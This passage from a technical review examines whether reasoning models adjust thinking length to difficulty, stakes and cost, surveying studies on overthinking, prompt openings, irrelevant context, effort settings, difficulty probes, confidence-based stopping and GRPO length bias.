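Sometimes more thinking really does lower accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, between 7% and 11% of the answers in that study were right with no thinking and wrong after the full trace. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks where this happens often enough to reduce average accuracy. One prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements, and asks how many fruits you have, which is always two.

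The researchers varied the length of thinking in two ways. In the controlled design, they asked for different amounts of thinking. In the natural design, they didn't specify an amount, but sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In both designs, Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect on the counting task with little thinking, but fell to between 85% and 90% with more. When the question included five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural design. When the models had to predict students' grades from their habits, longer thinking made Claude Opus 4 rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few worked examples largely fixed this. Accuracy did not decline in this way on standard arithmetic tests.

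The controlled design gives better evidence that the extra thinking caused the errors, because in the natural design a model may have written a long trace after it had already gone wrong. But the controlled design also changes the prompt by asking for more thinking, and the amount requested correlated only modestly with the amount the models produced. A drop in accuracy can even be an artefact of the measurement. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped at the end of its traces because 27% of them contained mathematical formatting that pushed the forced answer towards "A".

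The predictions about stakes and cost still hold when too much thinking lowers accuracy, but the best length is never beyond the point where accuracy peaks, because further thinking would cost more and achieve less. As the stakes rise, the best length approaches that peak and goes no further. On the fruit question the peak is close to zero for Claude Opus 4, so it should answer almost at once whether the answer is worth $1 or $1 million. Thinking longer for the million would be a mistake, though perhaps an understandable one for a system that has learned that thinking usually helps. A test of stakes therefore needs problems on which the model would normally stop while accuracy is still rising.

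### Openings and irrelevant text

The first word of a response can greatly change how long a model thinks, even when the problem and the stakes stay the same. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest responses of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The short ones usually began with "To" or "First", and the long ones with "Okay" or "Alright". When forced to begin with "To", the model gave responses that were 5.4 times shorter on average, and a 32-billion-parameter version gave responses that were 3.3 times shorter. On hard tasks, however, the smaller model kept only 60% of its usual accuracy and the larger one 68%.

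The first word of a trace might matter only because it leads to different sentences. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Opening* by replacing "Okay" or "Alright" at the start of traces with "To" and leaving the next 199 tokens unchanged. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest of their three models then continued for an average of 419 tokens instead of 1,461, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. Replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay" lengthened the rest of the trace from 48 tokens to 510. The effect was much weaker on programming problems, where switching to an opening associated with short traces cut the remaining length by 5% to 13%.

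Liu and colleagues also stopped the model from attending to the first word at the few later positions where it most affected the next prediction. This removed between 51% and 96% of the difference in length between outputs that opened with "First" and those that opened with "Okay". The opening word seems to keep influencing how long the model writes. All three models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the effect may be weaker in models trained differently.

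Irrelevant text usually shortens a model's thinking, the opposite of the effect of "Okay". Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange, or together with a second problem. After the Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b's thinking on olympiad-level mathematics fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. The largest reduction in thinking was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA Diamond after an unrelated exchange, and its accuracy fell by less than one point. In the one exception, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote slightly more on the mathematics after an unrelated exchange.

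The extra text makes models more likely to stop once they have an answer. The researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. The model ended its thinking 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Asking gpt-oss-120b for maximum effort lengthened its thinking by only about 14%, both with and without the Shakespeare passage, so the passage still halved the length of its thinking.

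Adding a few hundred irrelevant tokens to the prompt shortened Qwen3.5-27B's thinking by 18%. Each new token takes slightly more compute when the prompt is longer, so a model that economizes on compute might think a little less. But in the exponential example, a reduction of that size would be sensible only if the compute per token rose by about 85%, far more than a few hundred tokens could add. Training another model on prompts with irrelevant text largely restored the length of its thinking, which suggests that much of the shortening is a habit that fails on unfamiliar prompts.

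### Controls for a test of effort

Swapping one word or adding a passage of Shakespeare to a prompt can change effort far more than doubling the stakes should. An experiment on stakes should therefore use the same model and problems, with prompts that match in length and wording except for the amount at stake. One prompt could offer $100 for a correct answer, another $900 for a correct answer, and a third $900 whether the answer is right or wrong. If thinking also gets longer with the third prompt, the model is responding to the mention of a large sum and not to the stakes. The experiment should also repeat the comparison with several wordings, in case one of them changes effort for an unrelated reason, such as making the model more likely to begin with "Okay".

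Researchers should record the first word of each trace but be careful about holding it fixed. If high stakes make a model begin with "Okay", and "Okay" makes it think longer, the stakes may affect its effort through that word. Forcing every trace to begin the same way could then hide a real effect of the stakes. Comparing traces with free and forced openings would show how much of the effect depends on the first word.

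Researchers need to measure the gain curve separately at each level of stakes, in case the wording of the stakes affects how well the model reasons. They also need to set a generous limit on trace length, because they often record a trace that reaches the limit as a failure, as in the Project Euler study. If higher stakes cause more traces to reach the limit, the experiment will underestimate the increase in effort and may show a false drop in accuracy.

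## Does thinking length follow difficulty?

Reasoning models generally think longer on harder problems, but how closely thinking length follows difficulty depends on how difficulty is measured. Researchers have compared thinking length with the number of steps a problem takes, how often a model gets it wrong, and how long people need to solve it, and the results don't always agree.

### Counting the steps

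*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* defines a question's complexity as the smallest number of basic steps needed to solve it correctly. Under its "compute law", an ideal model's average number of thinking tokens should be proportional to this number. The number is usually impossible to find, so the paper tests two consequences of the law. A question that needs more steps should get at least as much thinking as one that needs fewer, and two unrelated questions asked together should get as much thinking as the total they get when asked separately.

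For the first test, the researchers wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and programming, and made 30 versions of each. In one question, the model has to update a small matrix by a fixed rule, once in version 1 and thirty times in version 30. They gave every version to 11 models, with eight attempts each, and averaged the thinking lengths over the 40 questions. For ten of the models, the rank correlation between version number and thinking length was at least 0.967, where 1 would mean that the average length rose with every version. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, had a correlation of 0.875 overall, but only 0.15 on programming and −0.35 on language, where it tended to write less as the questions got longer.

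A model can get a high correlation on this test without regulating how long it thinks. If it writes out every matrix update, thirty updates will take far more text than one. The test does show that most of these models carry out the extra steps instead of skipping them.

The second test is harder to pass by following a procedure. The researchers took 250 pairs of competition mathematics problems, with the two problems in each pair drawn from different subjects. They measured the gap between the thinking length when both problems were asked together and the sum of the lengths when they were asked separately. The average gap ranged from 32% to 53% of the average sum. For two problems that took a total of 3,000 tokens separately, a typical gap would be about 1,000 to 1,600 tokens.

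Some of this gap is sampling noise. Suppose the lengths of repeated attempts have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log scale, as in the earlier example, and the two questions are about equally long. Eight attempts at each would then produce an average gap of nearly 20% even if the model's true averages added up exactly. The measured gaps are larger, so the models probably do break the rule, but by less than the raw figures.

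A system that weighs costs and benefits would obey the rule if each answer earned its own reward, because combining the questions would not change the best length for either. If the reward depends on getting both right, it should think less. In the exponential example, a 50% chance of failing the second question halves the value of solving the first, which lowers the best length for the first from 6,800 tokens to 5,400. The compute law also predicts that effort keeps rising with complexity, whereas the cost-benefit account predicts a fall once progress becomes too slow to justify more thinking. Since a system that weighs costs and benefits can break the law, a violation is only weak evidence that a model is not sensitive to them.

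One of the paper's examples is harder to defend as a sensible allocation of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 1,197 tokens on a squaring question, but only 817 on a question that combined it with a summation. It was also less accurate on the squaring question alone (38%) than on the combined question (50%).

The researchers then trained four models to follow the rule more closely. They sampled several correct traces for each question and its combinations, chose the ones whose lengths came closest to adding up, and had the models imitate about 3,900 of them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation between length and the number of steps in programming questions rose from 0.15 to 0.91. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by 4.8 points, compared with 1.7 points for a copy trained on randomly chosen correct traces. The training didn't penalize tokens or vary the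 stakes, so a model can learn to match length to difficulty just by imitating suitable examples.

### Puzzles that defeat the model

Thinking can get shorter when a puzzle is too hard for the model. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

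The researchers ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and o3-mini at two effort settings. As the puzzles grew, the models at first thought longer while their accuracy declined. Near the size where accuracy fell to almost zero, their thinking began to shorten, although most traces were well below the length limit. Thinking length dropped most for o3-mini and least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

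Shojaee and colleagues call the drop counterintuitive and take it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale. The cost-benefit account also predicts a drop when more thinking is unlikely to help, and some of their results suggest that this was the case. On towers of eight or more disks, the solutions Claude tried in its traces were almost never right, whether they came early or late. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 also failed on the largest puzzles when given many attempts and far more tokens in total.

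The turning point differed between models and was close to each model's point of failure. A shared rule such as "write less about puzzles with more than eight disks" would not produce this pattern. But each model could have learned to give up on the kinds of problems it failed in training. Varying the reward or the price of tokens might have distinguished this habit from a judgement that more thinking wasn't worthwhile, but the experiment varied neither.

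The number of moves was also a poor guide to difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. On the tower, its first mistake came at around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. Giving the models an explicit algorithm for the tower didn't help, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same size, so their main difficulty was carrying out a long sequence of steps without a mistake rather than finding a method. A tiny error rate is enough to cause a sudden collapse. If each move were 99.5% reliable, a model would complete a five-disk tower (31 moves) 86% of the time, an eight-disk tower (255 moves) 28% of the time and a ten-disk tower (1,023 moves) less than 1% of the time.

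A blog post that Conffab shared as *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2026) objects to using the Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles to measure reasoning. Output limits are a more specific problem. If a move takes ten tokens to write, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen. The thirteen-disk solution exceeds the 64,000-token limit that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had, so neither model could have written it out in full, however much it thought. The limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution would need only about 2,600 tokens.

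The other problem is that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. The researchers used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs of people, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. A model that stops early on such a puzzle is right to do so, even though a scoring program would record a failure. The drop in thinking is informative only for puzzles that have a solution the model has room to write out.

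All the models in the study came out by early 2025. Newer models' thinking length may start to fall only at much larger puzzle sizes, or not at all. The step-counting test included a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose thinking length had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the number of steps. With a correlation that high over 30 versions, any decline at the end must have been slight or brief. But 30 versions may not have been enough to reach the point at which thinking length fell on Apple's puzzles.

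### Changing the method

A model can respond to a harder problem by changing its method as well as by thinking longer. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) studied this in *Are More Tokens Rational?* using their Variable Attribution Task. The model sees a set of trials, each showing which variables are on and whether an outcome occurred. It has to find the two variables that determine the outcome through a logical rule. The researchers generated 3,000 problems using ten rules and 3 to 16 variables, which gave between 3 and 120 possible pairs.

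One way to solve such a problem is to check each pair in turn against all the trials. The other is to go through the trials and cross off the pairs that each one rules out. Testing pairs requires keeping track of only one pair at a time, while elimination requires a list of all the remaining pairs.

How well elimination works depends on the rule. Suppose the outcome occurs in a trial where 8 of 16 variables are on. If the rule is "both must be on", the trial leaves 28 of the 120 possible pairs and rules out every variable that was off. If the rule is "exactly one must be on" (XOR), 64 pairs remain, and every variable is still in at least one of them.

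Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen3 reasoning model, and a related model for each that lacked the same reasoning training. Another language model classified the method used in each response and agreed with human labels on 86 out of 100 examples. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables, but increasingly used elimination as the number of variables rose. This shift was weaker for XOR and its opposite, and the Qwen models hardly shifted at all for those rules. DeepSeek-R1's responses also grew roughly in proportion to the numbers of variables and trials, and were longer for the XOR-like rules.

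The researchers conclude that "resource rationality", meaning the best use of limited computation, emerges when models think at length, even if their training doesn't penalize computation. In their view, the models switch methods when the benefit of eliminating pairs outweighs the effort of tracking them. The models' choices fit the problems' structure well, since they used elimination most where it removes the most pairs.

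But the experiment didn't vary stakes or cost, and the researchers didn't measure the burden of tracking pairs, which is the cost in their explanation. A model could learn to use elimination on large tables from many worked examples of people doing so, without comparing any costs. The related models without the extra reasoning training made a similar shift, which fits this explanation at least as well as the researchers' own.

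The statistical evidence for a finely balanced choice is also limited. The number of possible pairs was the best single predictor of the method, but its pseudo-*R*² was only 0.147, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Adding the number of trials and its interaction with the number of pairs raised this only to 0.160. Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the longer responses. Models may need more text to keep track of intermediate results because their attention is limited. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right at every size, so the experiment can't show whether it could have been just as accurate with less thinking.

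### People and models on the same problems

Another measure of difficulty is how long people take. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with the length of reasoning models' thinking on the same problems. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's speed depends heavily on its hardware (MIT's news report on the study, *The cost of thinking*, 2025). The seven types of problem included arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and the ARC challenge, in which the solver has to work out how one coloured grid becomes another. For both people and models, arithmetic was the least demanding and ARC the most.

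*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's thinking length and human response times averaged 0.57 within each type of problem and was 0.97 across types. Within a type, then, thinking length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times. The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven types of problem, which differ in many ways besides difficulty, including how much there is to read.

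Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT that the convergence was striking because the people who build these models don't care whether the models solve problems the way humans do. The study is strong evidence that thinking length isn't arbitrary. But it compares different problems rather than changing the stakes on the same one, so it doesn't show how people or models would respond if a right answer became more valuable.

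*PNAS*, which had published the study, later published three letters criticizing it. Only one, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), presented new experimental evidence. Vankov and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b six of the seven types of problem, either removing its thinking or changing its effort setting. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although two-digit sums take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing a pattern in their training data, where harder problems come with longer solutions.

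Their result is compatible with the correlation, because a model could write more about harder problems even if the extra text didn't help. But the result suggests that, on those five types of problem, the correlation is more a habit than a sensible use of tokens. If a model can do nearly as well without thinking, it has little reason to think at all, and even less to think longer about the problems people find hard.

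An average could still hide a few difficult problems where thinking makes a real difference, even if the model gets most of the others right without it. Wang left arithmetic out of a later analysis because current reasoning models made almost no mistakes on it. To find out, researchers would need to measure the gain from thinking separately for easy and hard problems within each type.

The other two letters raised more general objections, which Hu and Wang summarise. Y. Hu argued that a written trace can help the model produce later text without faithfully recording its computation. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to show that two systems can have similar patterns of behaviour without working in the same way.

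De Varda and colleagues replied to each letter. They argued that a trace's length can reflect how much thinking a problem takes even if the trace isn't faithful, and that the similarity between people and models is a robust finding that needs an explanation. They placed this similarity at the "rational" level, meaning that people and models may respond similarly to a problem's demands even if their internal processes differ. In response to Vankov and colleagues, they pointed to links between traces and accuracy and said that trace length increases with complexity, though it starts very low on trivial sums.

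The first reply is convincing for measuring effort, because generating a token takes computation whatever the token means. Even according to the second reply, the correlation doesn't reveal the mechanism, so the models might compare costs with benefits or might have learned a rule that follows difficulty.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of training matters. Hu and Wang cite an earlier comparison between reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and student models trained to imitate their traces. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the students. Hu and Wang take this as evidence that reinforcement learning produces the human-like pattern, but student models are often smaller and less capable, which could also weaken the correlation. In the experiment with 3,900 selected traces, moreover, imitation strengthened the link between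 length and difficulty.

### Failed attempts

A correlation across problems is weak evidence of when a model gives up on a particular one. Wang examined this using data released by de Varda and colleagues, starting with the ARC puzzles. Five reasoning models tended to think longer about puzzles that took people longer, but the rank correlations were 0.16 to 0.30, well below the average of 0.57 within problem types. These puzzles were also very hard for the models. Of gpt-oss-120b's 389 scorable answers, 322 were wrong. Thinking length may therefore follow human response times less closely on problems that a model usually fails.

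Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter. Each model attempted each puzzle only once in the data, so the model result is mostly a comparison between models that solved a puzzle and models that didn't. It can't show what one model would do over repeated attempts.

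People's recorded actions suggest that some gave up early. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 grid edits, while the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed traces, by contrast, contained more expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang adjusted for length. The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning. For relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors, the direction of the difference depended on the analysis.

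A difference between the puzzles may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Apple study, in which models wrote less about the puzzles they couldn't solve. A prompt for the Tower of Hanoi states the number of disks, so the difficulty is clear from the start, whereas an ARC puzzle can look simple until several ideas have failed.

Long failed attempts are not necessarily wasteful, because continuing may often lead to a solution. Wang proposes testing this by randomly assigning different token limits to the same model on the same puzzle.

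### Does the effort setting act as a ceiling?

Hu and Wang also tested whether a model's similarity to people changes when a user asks it to think more or less. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the original types of problem, leaving out ARC. The correlation between thinking length and human response time was positive in every case, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91, and hardly changed with the effort setting. Across types of problem, it was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high.

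They conclude that the setting places an upper limit on thinking, but that training, not the setting, determines how the model distributes its thinking among problems.

The main weakness is that the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the models used almost the same average number of tokens at high effort as at low effort. The differences were larger for some logic and relational problems, but still small compared with the differences between types of problem. Hu and Wang state in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length of thinking. That is largely what happened, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the correlation would respond to a real change in effort.

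The statistical tests don't provide much support either. Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 2.4 times more likely if the setting had no effect on the correlation than if it had one. By the convention they use, a ratio below 3 is inconclusive.

An effort setting could greatly change thinking length without changing its correlation with human response times. Suppose a model writes 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens on three problems at high effort, and half as much on each at low effort. On a log scale, halving every length subtracts the same amount from each, so the correlation stays the same. A stable correlation therefore can't show that the setting only caps thinking length.

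A ceiling would produce a different pattern. If low effort capped traces at 1,000 tokens, the three traces would have 500, 1,000 and 1,000 tokens. Shortening only the long traces would usually weaken the correlation. Hu and Wang found no such weakening, so if there was a ceiling, few traces can have reached it.

The way the effort setting works also doesn't fit the idea of a fixed budget. Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that choosing low effort for a gpt-oss model puts the line "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The model learned in training how to respond to that line, and the sampling process doesn't count tokens or stop the thinking at a limit. A model could still have learned to behave as if it had a ceiling, but showing this would require evidence from the distribution of thinking lengths. Because the setting is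 only text, the software can accidentally fail to insert it, so researchers should check the exact prompt the model received.

Effort settings can have much larger effects in other models and tasks than they did in Hu and Wang's experiment. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, which studied models making a series of choices, moving GPT-5 from minimal to low effort multiplied the estimated cost by nearly 30, and moving it to medium multiplied the cost by more than 100. This is partly because minimal effort involves very little thinking, so even a few hundred tokens per step is a large proportional increase.

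Hu and Wang's detailed analysis of arithmetic is more informative than their null result. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. They made each comparison for two models, with numbers written as digits and as words, which gave 16 comparisons per effort setting. At low effort, the traces for the harder version had more tokens in all 16. Across all three settings, they had more tokens in 47 of 48. But the three sets of comparisons are far from independent, because changing the setting hardly changed the traces.

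Carrying clearly affected people's response times when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. The larger model also wrote significantly more for sums in digits when they required carrying. Carrying may add a step that the model writes down, as extra updates did in the matrix questions. The difference would be hard to explain if models simply wrote long traces for anything that looks like mathematics. The result supports a link between trace length and the work a problem needs, but it doesn't show that the model considers whether the work is worthwhile.

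A better use of the effort setting would be to compare how much it lengthens thinking on easy and hard problems. Suppose high effort is equivalent to halving the cost of each token. In the exponential example, with a time scale of 500 tokens, the best length would rise 14%, from about 2,400 tokens to 2,700. With a time scale of 10,000 tokens, it would rise 39%, from 17,900 to 24,800. A model that treated the setting as a change in cost should therefore lengthen its thinking by a larger percentage on harder problems, whereas a model that had only learned to write more when given the word "high" might lengthen it by the same percentage on all of them. Thinking length could correlate almost equally well with human response times in both models, but only the first model would have a steeper slope at high effort in a plot of log length against log response time.

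## Ways training could produce the pattern without weighing costs

A model that thinks longer about harder problems might be weighing costs against benefits, but training could produce the same pattern in at least five other ways, and more than one may operate in the same model. These explanations are hard to tell apart when only difficulty varies, but they predict different results when the stakes, the cost of thinking or its benefit change.

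### Harder problems take more steps

The simplest explanation is that harder problems have longer solutions. As with the matrix questions, a model that writes out every step will write more when there are more steps, without judging how much thinking a problem is worth. It could learn this habit from worked solutions, or from rewards for answers it can reach only by writing out the steps.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions took more thinking, but that among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones did better. Harder questions could take more thinking because they need more steps, while some attempts at the same question may run longer because they include detours and mistakes.

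In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the imitation explanation by training a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with a route and a record of every step that a standard search algorithm, A*, took to find it. The number of steps measures exactly how much work a maze needs. Nothing in the training mentioned stakes or penalized token use. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more steps. Imitation alone can therefore make a model's traces longer when a problem needs more work.

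On mazes from one of the other generators, the link disappeared. The model found a valid route on only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. If it had learned to run A* reliably, its traces would have matched the algorithm's on any maze. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their evidence is good for this model, but it had only about 380 million parameters and failed on nearly all the empty grids. Large reasoning models can solve many unfamiliar problems, so they may have learned procedures that carry over better.

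Extra steps are probably not the whole explanation in large models. After correcting for length, Gjølbye and colleagues still found changes in internal states on harder problems. These changes were more pronounced where the traces switched strategy more often and contained more signs that the model was monitoring its uncertainty.

If length depends only on the number of steps, changing the stakes or the price of tokens should have no effect. But the model can still appear sensitive to the benefit of thinking. Thinking rarely helps with a question about an obscure date, and there are few steps to write down, so both this explanation and the cost-benefit account predict a short trace. A better test would be a problem that usually prompts a long calculation, but where the calculation can't change the answer. A model that just writes out the usual steps would do the calculation anyway.

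### Learned lengths for kinds of problem

A model may also have learned how long its traces usually are for each kind of problem. If olympiad geometry came with long traces in training and unit conversions with short ones, the model will write traces of similar length for new questions that resemble them. This requires the model to pick up signs of difficulty from the question, and several studies have found such signs in models' activations before the models start writing.

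These studies use probes, which are simple formulas, usually weighted sums, that researchers fit to a model's activations to predict something, such as how hard a problem is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted probes to 60 models. The best rank correlation was 0.88 with how hard students found a set of American competition mathematics problems, and 0.81 with human difficulty ratings for programming problems. For grade-school mathematics, where the ratings came from language models' success rates, it was only 0.58. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a probe could sort olympiad-style problems by difficulty.

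Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for language models, but they used different problems for each. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used the same competition problems for both. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation with human difficulty was 0.83 or 0.84 at every effort setting. The correlation with the model's own success rate was lower, falling from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort.

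The model's traces also got longer as problems got harder for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the model spends more tokens on problems people find hard, even when it can solve them reliably. That would suggest a learned response to signs of difficulty. However, traces got shorter as the model's success rate rose, and the study doesn't separate the two influences. A problem the model always solves may still need many steps.

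A rule based largely on vocabulary could make a model's thinking effort follow human difficulty fairly closely. A formula that used only the words in each question, ignoring their order, had a correlation of 0.74 with human difficulty, compared with 0.15 for the question's length.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, used probes to predict the length of a model's thinking. They took the model's activations at the marker that opens the thinking, after the model had read the question but before it had written anything. On competition mathematics, predicted and actual lengths correlated above 0.8 across models of several sizes.

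They then compared the average activations for the easiest questions with those for four harder levels. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction and were larger for harder levels. Adding a small amount of this direction to the activations made the models think longer, and subtracting it made them think less, while the final answer stayed about the same length. This happened at least partly because adding the direction made the closing marker less likely and subtracting it made the marker more likely.

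Sheng and colleagues describe this as planning, but the probe alone doesn't show that a model plans how long to think. A teacher can often predict how much a student will write about an exam question before the student has decided. The experiments that changed the activations are stronger evidence, because they show that this direction affects when thinking stops. Since the direction came from comparing easy questions with hard ones, adding it may make a model respond as though the question were harder, without changing any planned length. Either way, the direction links apparent difficulty to length, as this explanation requires.

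Any length the model has set at the start can change as it writes. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to predict how many tokens remained in a response, mostly using ordinary language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A probe that read the activations throughout the response was more accurate than counting down from an initial prediction in 13 of 20 comparisons. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens, compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar points elsewhere. The probe may have been reacting to the word itself, so this jump is weaker evidence of revision than the countdown comparison.

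Fan, Han and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *CoThink*, that models can't judge difficulty beforehand and so apply the same caution to everything. On five competition questions that four models all solved, an ordinary model averaged 770 tokens and three reasoning models averaged between 3,610 and 6,067. Reasoning models can therefore write far more than a problem needs, but their effort still varied. One of them averaged 823 tokens on grade-school problems and 10,208 on the full set of competition problems.

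If a model has learned a set length of thinking for each kind of problem, changing the stakes or the price of thinking should matter only when the new wording makes the problem look like a different kind. Rewording an easy problem to sound like an olympiad problem should make the model think longer. Two problems that look alike should get similar amounts of thinking, even if thinking helps with only one of them.

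### Stopping at a fixed level of confidence

A model may learn to stop thinking once it is confident enough in its answer. It could learn this by imitation if the reasoning traces it trains on usually end once the writer is sure. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes stopping rules of this kind, in which a single threshold makes the model think longer on questions where it takes longer to become confident.

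Models' activations contain information that could support such a rule. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe could predict whether a model's next intermediate answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues cut 480 traces from Nemotron-Nano-8B just before each "Wait" and had the model answer immediately. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Further thinking helped most when confidence was low and added little on average when it was high. A confidence threshold could therefore avoid much unnecessary thinking without taking account of the stakes.

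After Nemotron's confidence first reached 95%, it wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, so a rule of stopping at 95% doesn't describe its behaviour. Its threshold might be higher or depend on another measure.

A training experiment gives better evidence that confidence affects stopping. Hosseini and colleagues trained four models to predict their own confidence partway through their traces, without rewarding brevity. The models then used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average on ordinary questions, with no significant change in accuracy. In a separate comparison on two of the models, training with correct confidence labels shortened responses by 11.7% and 9.7%, while training with shuffled labels left one model's response length almost unchanged and increased the other's by 4%. Training one of the models to predict its position in the trace also shortened its responses by 7.3%, so confidence isn't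 the only signal that can have this effect.

A fixed threshold differs from the best stopping rule in a way that the exponential example makes precise. At the best length, the accuracy that further thinking could still add is:

$$D\,e^{-n^*/T} = \frac{cT}{S}$$

With a time scale of 2,000 tokens and a price of $0.00001 per token, the model should stop with 2 percentage points still to gain if the answer is worth $1, and with 0.2 points still to gain if it is worth $10. If progress is slower, with a time scale of 10,000 tokens, the model should stop with 10 points still to gain at $1. A system that weighs costs and benefits would therefore seek more certainty when the stakes are high and accept less when certainty costs more, while a system with a fixed threshold would seek the same certainty whatever the stakes or the cost.

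The threshold and cost-benefit accounts differ most on problems the model can't solve. *Conformal Thinking* gives an example in which Qwen3-8B's confidence fluctuated without ever reaching the threshold. With no other stopping rule, the model would continue until it hit the length limit, whereas under the cost-benefit account it should give up. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that wrong attempts tended to be long and unproductive, which is consistent with a threshold. But a threshold alone can't easily explain why models wrote less about the largest puzzles in the Apple study.

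### A training objective that favours long wrong answers

GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, is biased towards long wrong answers, which could also make length follow difficulty. GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward for that question from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, and two are right and earn a reward of 1 while two are wrong and earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1.

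Now suppose that one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and the other has 4,000. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so the penalties per token are:

$$\frac{-1}{1{,}000} = -0.001 \qquad\qquad \frac{-1}{4{,}000} = -0.00025$$

Each token in the short wrong answer gets four times the penalty, so over many updates, training should discourage short wrong answers more than long ones. For right answers, the division favors short ones by giving each of their tokens a larger reward. A model could therefore learn to answer briefly on questions it usually gets right and at length on questions it usually gets wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* makes the same argument but describes the effect as modest in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance.

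*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested a modified version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by the same constant for every answer. Each token in the two wrong answers above would then get an equal penalty. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, though responses still grew longer as the rewards improved. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

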